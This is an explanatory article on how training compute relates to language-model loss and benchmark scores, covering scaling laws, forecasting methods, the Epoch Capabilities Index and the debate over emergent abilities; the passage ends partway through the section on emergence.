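# How added training compute changes what language models can do, and whether benchmarks capture it

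## Training compute, loss and benchmark scores

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Since 2020, developers have improved these models in large part by using more computation to train them. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 1,600 times as many. Models trained with more computation predict text better and can do things that smaller models could not. Researchers disagree about how those abilities appear and how well tests measure them. To follow the disagreement, a reader needs to know how people measure compute, what loss is, and how benchmark scores are produced.

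### Parameters, tokens and operations

Training sets the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. A program feeds the model some text, compares the model's probabilities with what came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, which are the short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks that software cuts text into. The training text in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

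Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple rule gives it to within about 10% for ordinary models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the total is about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the model, gives 3.14 × 10²³, based on a slightly more exact parameter count.

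Under the same rule, a developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles a model's parameters can train it on only half as many tokens.

### Loss and the scaling laws

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Researchers average this over a large body of text kept out of training. An average loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

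Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a power law as any one of model size, data or compute grew, provided that the others did not hold it back. For compute spent in the best way, their formula is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the compute and C₀ a fitted constant. Under a power law, every multiplication of compute by the same factor cuts the loss by the same percentage. The percentage here is small: ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a doubling lowers it by about 3%. The formula has no floor, so in principle the loss could fall all the way to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not hold forever, and wrote that the curve must flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it in their range.

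Two years later a group at DeepMind put the floor in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with N for parameters and D for training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. Together these two make up the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

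The constants first published for this formula were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, compared with E = 1.69 and b = 0.28 in the original. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The new constants support the original paper's main advice, which the published constants did not quite support.

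Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most new compute into model size. For a tenfold increase in compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times as large and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice in 2022, finding that size and data should grow in equal proportion, by a factor of about 3.2 each. In practice, that comes to around 20 tokens per parameter; GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

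| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by the rule of six | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Loss by the formula | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Score on the MMLU benchmark | 60.0% | 67.6% |

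Gopher was short of data, and making it still larger could have removed at most 0.05 of its loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the Kaplan paper had gone wrong because of its learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the size of the adjustments shrinks during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the Kaplan setup, in which the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.84, then corrected one thing at a time. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, the opening phase in which the adjustments start small, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run lowered it only to 0.57, and tuning the optimizer separately for each model size gave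 0.50, the Hoffmann value, even with no learning-rate decay. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a compatible answer mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which are a large share of the total in very small models.

A curve that fits the data well can still extrapolate badly. Both papers fitted clean curves to their own data, but one paper's advice was costly for models a hundred times larger. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both versions of the formula and, on one large collection of training runs, cuts the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds.

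The size of the effect depends on whether one measures the total loss or only its reducible part. Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 applies to the total loss. For the reducible part, Pearce and Song derive an exponent between 0.155 and 0.178 from the Hoffmann formula, so ten times the compute removes 30 to 34% of that part. At Chinchilla's scale, the reducible part is only about 0.16 out of a total loss of 1.97, so removing a third of it lowers the total by less than 3%.

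Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in benchmark scores. Chinchilla's loss was 3.5% lower than Gopher's on web pages from the Pile, a public text collection, though some of that difference may come from test text that was also in Chinchilla's larger training set. Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Scaling laws for loss do not predict how many points a given drop in loss will add.

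### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In post-training, which follows, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program makes successful kinds of output more likely. Inference, the use of the finished model, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model the size of GPT-3 therefore needs about 350 billion operations per token, and a model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers uses far more compute than one that answers immediately.

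Until recently, most language models received about a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to improve performance with much larger amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. By the same analysis, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Such reversals in a plot of scores against total training compute do not contradict the scaling laws, which describe only pretraining.

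It is also hard to decide what counts as a model's training compute. Epoch AI raised, but did not settle, the question of whether the compute used to train a large model should count toward a smaller model if the large one generates training data for it. Published figures normally cover only the final training run and leave out the experiments that led up to it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and that in 2025 the company used about as much compute for inference as for research and training together.

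Most compute figures for recent models are estimates by outsiders. The GPT-3 and Chinchilla papers reported parameter and token counts, from which anyone could calculate training compute, but leading laboratories now rarely publish either. For GPT-4, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives a likely figure of around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated training compute from the probable hardware, partly using satellite images of a data center in Arizona. It assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for between 90 and 165 days. The high ends of those ranges give 4.6 times as much chip time as the low ends.

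Where even such evidence is missing, Epoch AI has inferred a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates are reasonable for counting large models, but they cannot be used as evidence that compute predicts scores, because they were derived from the scores.

### How a benchmark turns outputs into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. On MMLU, for example, each question has four possible answers and the score is the percentage the model gets right, so blind guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Hoffmann and colleagues report an average of 89.8% for human experts. On tasks where the model must write its own answer, guessing earns close to zero. The maximum score is nominally 100%, though errors in an answer key can make the real ceiling lower.

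Scoring a language model's answers involves several choices. For multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues calculated the probability GPT-3 assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable one as its choice. Longer answers tend to be less probable because they contain more tokens, so for most tests the researchers compared the probability per token. On three datasets they instead adjusted for how probable each answer was without the question, because this gave better results on development data. They scored written answers by exact match with a reference answer or by word overlap, depending on which was standard for the test.

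The prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, can affect a benchmark score as much as the model does. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with only an instruction, 25.3% with one worked example in the prompt, and 41.5% with many, all without retraining. The effect of a prompt format can also reverse with model size. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues tried a fill-in-the-blank format with several examples. It raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered that of the smallest model in the series by almost 20%. A comparison of large and small models can therefore depend on the prompt format.

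Benchmark scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how they are counted. A model that solves a problem on 20% of independent tries will usually fail if it is scored on one try, but it will pass 89% of the time if it gets ten tries and needs only one success. Some benchmarks score a single try, some count any success among several tries, and others take the most common answer among many tries. Requiring success on every try lowers the score. A model that succeeds on 90% of tries will succeed on ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

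For longer tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, the model also needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. One harness might let the model run its code and read the error messages, while another might accept only a single, untested answer. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, so a better harness can raise it without further training.

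### The two disputes

Hardly anyone disputes that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. Scores averaged over many tasks also tend to change smoothly, but Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that single tasks vary widely, with some improving steadily, some levelling off, and some getting worse as models grow. Some researchers hold that the underlying abilities grow gradually and that, with suitable measurements, they can be forecast from smaller models. Others point to tasks on which every small model scores near chance and a larger one suddenly does well, and hold that this jump could not have been predicted from the small models' results.

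The other dispute is whether scores understate or overstate a model's real ability. A model may fail tasks it could have done because the tester used a poor prompt, allowed too few attempts or supplied a weak harness. Scores are too high if the test questions were in the training data, or if the benchmark contains only tidy, easily graded problems that leave out what makes real work hard. Both errors can affect the same score, and readers cannot tell from the score alone which is larger.

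## The case that abilities grow smoothly and can be forecast

Researchers who think they can forecast abilities start from the scaling laws for loss. They add that a given level of loss goes with a given level of skill, so benchmark scores must also follow from compute, though indirectly. They think an erratic or sudden-looking score curve usually means that someone used a coarse measure, trained too few small models or assumed the wrong shape for the link between loss and score. With a better account of that link, a developer could train a series of cheap models and roughly predict an expensive one's score before paying for it. The claim concerns averages over many questions, and hardly anyone thinks the method works for a single question.

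### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models by the same methods as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

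For a benchmark score, OpenAI chose HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems on which a program runs the model's code against tests. It forecast the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, in logarithmic form:

−(average of ln pass rate) = a / C^k

Here C is compute, and a and k are constants that OpenAI fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Averaging the logarithms of the pass rates gives hard problems more weight. If a model passes one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 2%, its ordinary average is 26%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 10%. Going from 2% to 4% on the hard problem raises the average of the logarithms as much as going from 50% to 100% on the easy one, so it shows early progress that barely changes the ordinary average.

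Using logarithms also limits which problems the method can cover. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and a very low one takes a huge number of attempts to estimate. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It showed its forecast for the third-easiest group, which was accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. On individual problems, performance sometimes got worse with scale even though the group average improved smoothly.

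OpenAI recorded the HumanEval predictions before training finished, so it could not have adjusted the curve to fit the result. But it did not publish GPT-4's compute or a table of errors, and nobody outside the company could repeat the forecast. This was also only one successful forecast, on problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the two-step method Meta used to forecast Llama 3's performance on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science.

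In the first step, Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations. It calculated each model's loss on the text of the correct answers, adjusted for length, and then fitted a line relating this loss to compute across the models. This loss is narrower than the one in the scaling laws, which covers all the text in a test set.

The second step converted the loss into accuracy using an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the score for guessing and near 100%. Meta fitted the curve to the small models and to its older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute and so supplied points higher up the curve. To forecast the accuracy of the largest Llama 3 model, Meta read its expected loss off the line and then found the matching accuracy on the S-curve.

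That model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small runs, and the forecast only slightly underestimated its score. The error was small for such a long extrapolation, although the Llama 2 models had already shown what the upper part of the S-curve looked like.

An error in the forecast loss produces an error in the forecast accuracy, and the size of that second error depends on where the model falls on the S-curve. Suppose accuracy runs from 25% to 100%, and at the curve's midpoint it rises 1.9 percentage points for each 0.01 drop in loss. If the forecast loss is off by 0.05, the forecast accuracy is off by about 9 points at the midpoint, but by less than 2 points when the model already gets about 96% right. The method is therefore least reliable where scores change fastest, which is usually the range a developer most wants to know about.

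It also needs a correct answer with a measurable probability, which multiple-choice tests provide. Thousands of programs might solve a programming problem, so it is much less clear which loss to use.

### Fitting the score to compute directly

A group at Apple dropped the intermediate step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning, factual recall, school mathematics and programming. For models with a fixed ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, they fitted

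−ln(score) = A / C^α

with separate constants A and α for each benchmark. This closely resembles OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, but it takes the logarithm of the average score where OpenAI averaged the logarithms. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1.

The formula has only two constants, yet it produces an S-shape. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times the compute halves the left-hand side. A benchmark on which a small model scores 6% would then go as follows:

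| Compute, relative to the small model | −ln(score) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | 6% |
| 10 | 1.39 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 84% |

Successive tenfold increases add 19, 25, 21 and 13 points. Viewed alone, the first rows show scores speeding up and the last rows show them levelling off, although the same rule holds throughout.

To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The errors averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A small error in points can still be large relative to the score. On LBPP, a programming test on which the models did poorly, the forecasts missed by 1.5 points, which was 13% of the actual score.

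They also tried a more flexible curve that can change slope partway. Its average error was 2.5 points, slightly worse than the simpler formula's. The difference came mainly from a few big misses, including one of 8.1 points on GSM8K. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so no single shape is clearly right for all of them.

Adding a term for data extends the formula to models trained on more or fewer tokens per parameter, with an average error of 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit. Another version predicts how often a model solves a HumanEval problem at least once in a given number of attempts, with an error of 2.8 points. In that version, failures fall faster with repeated attempts for models with more training compute.

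Krajewski and colleagues report that the direct method extrapolates better than the two-step method on their data, which they attribute to compounding errors in the two-step method. However, they tested it over a much shorter range than Meta or OpenAI did. Their factor of 6.7 is about the gap between neighboring sizes in a model family, while Meta's forecast covered a factor of thousands. They also fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because results closer to chance were too noisy. The method can therefore predict how an ability will grow once it has begun to show, but not when it will first appear.

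The formula is too generous in assuming that every score reaches 100% with enough compute. It has no minimum error comparable to the irreducible loss. For benchmarks with faulty questions or answer keys, the paper includes a variant with a lower ceiling.

### Learning from models that already exist

All these forecasts need a series of small models that one developer has trained in the same way. Most researchers cannot afford to train such a series, but they can download other people's models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024).

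Different developers get different results from the same compute, so their models' scores are badly scattered when plotted against compute. Ruan and colleagues found that models that do well on one standard benchmark tend to do well on others, and that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. Within a family of models, these factors rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, though families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. The researchers then fitted an S-curve from the factors to harder tasks. This let them use simpler tests and weaker models to predict the results of strong models, including GPT-4's results on tasks that require a series of actions.

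This method can forecast an existing model's performance on a new task without using the model's training compute. Forecasting a future model's performance also requires assuming that the model belongs to a family with a known efficiency.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models and tested over 2,000 more, on six benchmarks. Many of these models started from the same pretrained model and differed only in post-training, so one level of pretraining compute could have hundreds of scores.

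Averaging those scores would mix careful post-training with botched attempts. Taking the single best would reward flukes. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted an S-curve that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall on or below. Their fitting procedure does this by penalizing a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it. For 10²⁴ operations, about three times GPT-3's compute, they estimate these attainable scores:

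| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition problems in the MATH set | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning over long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

To test the method, researchers fitted a curve to models from one period and checked whether it held for the next. The periods ran from mid-2022 to March 2025, and most of the later ones were three months long. The curve was meant to sit above 98% of models. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of that target. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many newer models scored above the curve. People had learned to get more mathematical ability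 out of the same pretraining compute, so a forecast from compute alone was too low.

A 2-point error here means that 96% of new models fell under the line where 98% should have. It does not measure how far above the line the others scored. Even a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of only 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The researchers compared old and new models only over the range of compute that both covered, so they tested forecasts for later models of familiar sizes, not for models larger than any yet built.

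The paper helps explain why raw comparisons look disorderly. Before post-training, a larger model often scored below a smaller one from another family. Such reversals were much rarer among the best scores reached after post-training. On knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU-Pro, pretrained models were already close to the attainable score, but in mathematics and instruction-following they were well below it. Part of the apparent noise in the link between compute and ability therefore comes from testing models before they have been trained to use what they learned in pretraining. The estimates still depend on who post-trained which models, so a family that received little post-training could have reached higher scores than the curve shows.

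### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A forecast for one benchmark stops being useful once models approach its ceiling. To track progress for longer, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as of mid-2026.

The statistical idea comes from school testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. If some pupils sat both exams, their results show which was harder, so examiners can compare everyone's marks. Similarly, GPT-3 and a model from 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common, but researchers can compare them through a chain of other models tested on overlapping benchmarks.

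According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the index gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and relates them by

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

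| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of ability from a score of 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

In practice, the calculation starts with the scores and estimates ability from them. If a model scored 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, an ability of 150 would fit both scores. If it scored only 48% on ARC-AGI, that score would suggest an ability of 145, while the WeirdML score would still suggest 150. If both tests were equally noisy, the best single estimate would be close to 146, because a few points of ability change the ARC-AGI score much more than the WeirdML score, so the ARC-AGI score gives a more precise estimate. The real fit does this for all models and benchmarks at once, and also estimates how noisy each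 benchmark is.

The index uses no information about compute, release date or developer. Plotting ECI against training compute therefore compares two separately obtained quantities, as long as the plot excludes models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores.

Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so every other value is meaningful only relative to those two. This is one reason a published value can change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave ECIs of 166 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave the same models 169 and 166 on October 23, 2026.

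Both models rose, so new results for Astra alone probably don't explain the change. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, all values are fitted together, so new models and new test results can shift the value of a model whose own results have not changed. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method. The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), started from the assumption that scores rise roughly in a straight line with ability until they reach 0% or 100%. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a version that gives a range of plausible values for each model. The published values do not show whether the new data or the new method raised Astra's value.

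The scale's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, amplify changes of either kind for models above 150, because those models' values are extrapolated. If a refit shrank the estimated distance between the two fixed points by 8% and changed nothing else, a model at 166 would move to 169 and one at 164 to 167, which is close to what happened. ECI values are therefore comparable only within one edition of the index. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a value of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. Comparing it with Astra's older value of 166, instead of 169, would exaggerate the gain.

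Perfect scores cause a more technical problem because the formula never quite reaches 100%. Epoch AI records them as 99.9%, and Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% taken by itself puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it only 22 points above. A model's other results reduce this effect, but the strongest models have the most near-perfect scores.

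Rating models with a single number also means assuming that one general ability explains most results. This is a fair approximation because benchmark scores are strongly correlated, but it hides differences that matter to users. When Lee put Astra ahead overall, Astra led on the mathematics version of the index with a record 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

### Failed forecasts and the replies to them

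Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though the tests are simple to score and give the exact probability of the right answer. In 2024 Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explained why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Loss depends on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, but whether the model gets the question right also depends on the probabilities it gives to the particular wrong answers on offer.

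Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and the three wrong ones 8%, 6% and 4%, with the rest on text outside the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 20% and the wrong ones 25%, 3% and 2%. The probability of the correct answer has doubled and the loss on it has fallen from 2.3 to 1.6, but the larger model gets the question wrong. The extra training raised the total probability of the four options from 28% to 50%, and one wrong option gained more than the correct one.

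Schaeffer and colleagues studied this in five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The log-probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely. The link weakened when they measured that probability relative to only the other options, and weakened again when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which even an accurate forecast of the loss on correct answers leaves out. They proposed forecasting those probabilities too, and found signs that they also change regularly with scale.

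The Apple experiments suggest that much of this unpredictability averages out over a whole benchmark. The direct method's mean error was about 1.5 points on the study's six multiple-choice tests and 2.6 points on the other six. Probability may shift unpredictably between wrong answers on each question, but if the shifts help on some questions and hurt on others, the average can still follow a smooth curve. The shifts are a bigger problem for the two-step method, which relies on the loss on correct answers, and for forecasts on small sets of questions, where less cancels out.

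Lourie, Hu and Cho challenged such forecasts more broadly in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, followed a simple predictable trend. On the others, scores got worse with scale, moved up and down, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different training or test text, could also change the trend completely.

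This figure is consistent with the low errors of the direct method. The Apple group trained all its models with one recipe, used twelve popular benchmarks and left out results near chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho included tasks on which small models had barely begun to improve. Forecasts look good when a developer holds the recipe fixed and the ability is already visible, but neither condition holds for a random task in a random set-up. Developers can fix the recipe for their own models, but they have less control over whether an ability is already visible, particularly for the abilities they most want to forecast.

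Another reply is that many failed scaling laws come from badly trained small models. Two of the three researchers behind the 39% figure worked on *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which fitted scaling laws to models of only 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. The results depended mainly on how thoroughly the team tuned the hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably, and with 64 it was clear but imprecise. They got an accurate law only with 256.

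Small models need this much effort because good settings for them are rare. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings at every size will therefore tune the smallest models worst, which distorts the curve that the forecast extends. This fits Porian and colleagues' earlier finding that tuning each model size separately helped resolve the dispute between the Kaplan and Hoffmann laws. The two studies differ on how much it matters which parameters are counted. Lourie and colleagues found that this made little difference once they had tuned the models well.

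Better tuning improves only part of the forecast, because these experiments predict loss rather than ability. Even for loss, Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound as the curve is extended, and they recommend using small models more to learn which design works better at scale than to predict exact numbers. To get from loss to ability, they rely on Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models with the same loss have the same abilities even when their sizes, settings and architectures differ. This holds only if the pretraining data stays the same, so developers who improve their data between model generations, as most do, have to establish the link between loss and score again.

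## The case that some abilities appear suddenly

Other researchers accept the scaling laws for loss but hold that on some tasks, scores stay near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rise fast, with no sign of the rise in smaller models' scores. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, write that performance on such tasks "does not improve in a predictable fashion". The evidence is dated because it comes from models from 2020 to 2022, all far weaker than current ones.

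### GPT-3's arithmetic

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and gave every model ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems. The prompts contained 50 worked examples, and only an exactly correct answer counted. Three of the tests went as follows:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Four-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.0% | 0.15% | 0% |
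| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.1% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.5% | 0.30% | 0.05% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.5% | 0.55% | 0% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 8.9% | 0.75% | 0.15% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 11.9% | 0.90% | 0.15% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 55.5% | 8.4% | 0.40% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% | 80.4% | 25.5% |

Over the first six models, compute grows about 53-fold, but the number of correct three-digit sums out of 2,000 rises only from 3 to 18. The next model gets 168 right, and the largest gets about 1,600. Two-digit addition improves most steeply one model earlier, when the score rises from 11.9% to 55.5% with less than twice the compute.

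The largest model might have memorized the answers. To check, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems, and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model also often failed to carry a 1, which is the kind of mistake that comes from calculating.

The same eight models produced different curves on other tests in the paper. In one, they had to recover a word from a rotated version of its letters, such as "inevitably" from "lyinevitab". Scores rose with every increase in model size, from 4.6% to 37.9%. On another test, which asked for words spelled backwards, scores stayed flat, and even the best model got fewer than 1 in 200 right.

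### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a developer can predict a large model's overall loss but not its specific abilities. Loss is an average over a wide range of text, and any single task is a tiny part of what the model can produce, so the score on one task can change rapidly while the average changes smoothly. They compared this to the weather, where single days are harder to predict than seasonal averages.

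The paper gives two examples besides GPT-3's arithmetic. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30% on MMLU, little better than guessing, while the largest scored 60%. A series of Google models that write computer programs improved very little as their size grew a hundredfold. The share of their programs that solved the problem then rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters.

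Google's 2022 PaLM models show the same contrast on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Google's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* reports that the average score on 58 of these tests rose linearly with the logarithm of scale. The abstract of *PaLM*, the paper on the same models, reports discontinuous improvements on a significant number of individual tests.

A model's answers can change in stages while its loss on the right answer falls smoothly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports how GPT-3 models of different sizes responded when asked to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger models favored George Washington for both questions, and only still larger models got both right.

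### The definition of emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave this view its standard definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they add that it could not have been predicted directly by extrapolating from smaller models. They describe scores that typically stay near random up to some threshold of scale and then climb well above random. They call this pattern a phase transition, after the abrupt changes of state in physics.

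"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) collects published results for several model families, chiefly GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and an earlier Google family, LaMDA. It plots each task's score against training compute in FLOP. Plots against parameter count look similar, because compute grew roughly in proportion to parameter count in most of these families.

| Task | Models | Last model near chance (FLOP) | First model well above chance (FLOP) | Ratio |
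|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²² | 2 |
| The same | LaMDA | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.0 × 10²³ | 39 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 |

Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

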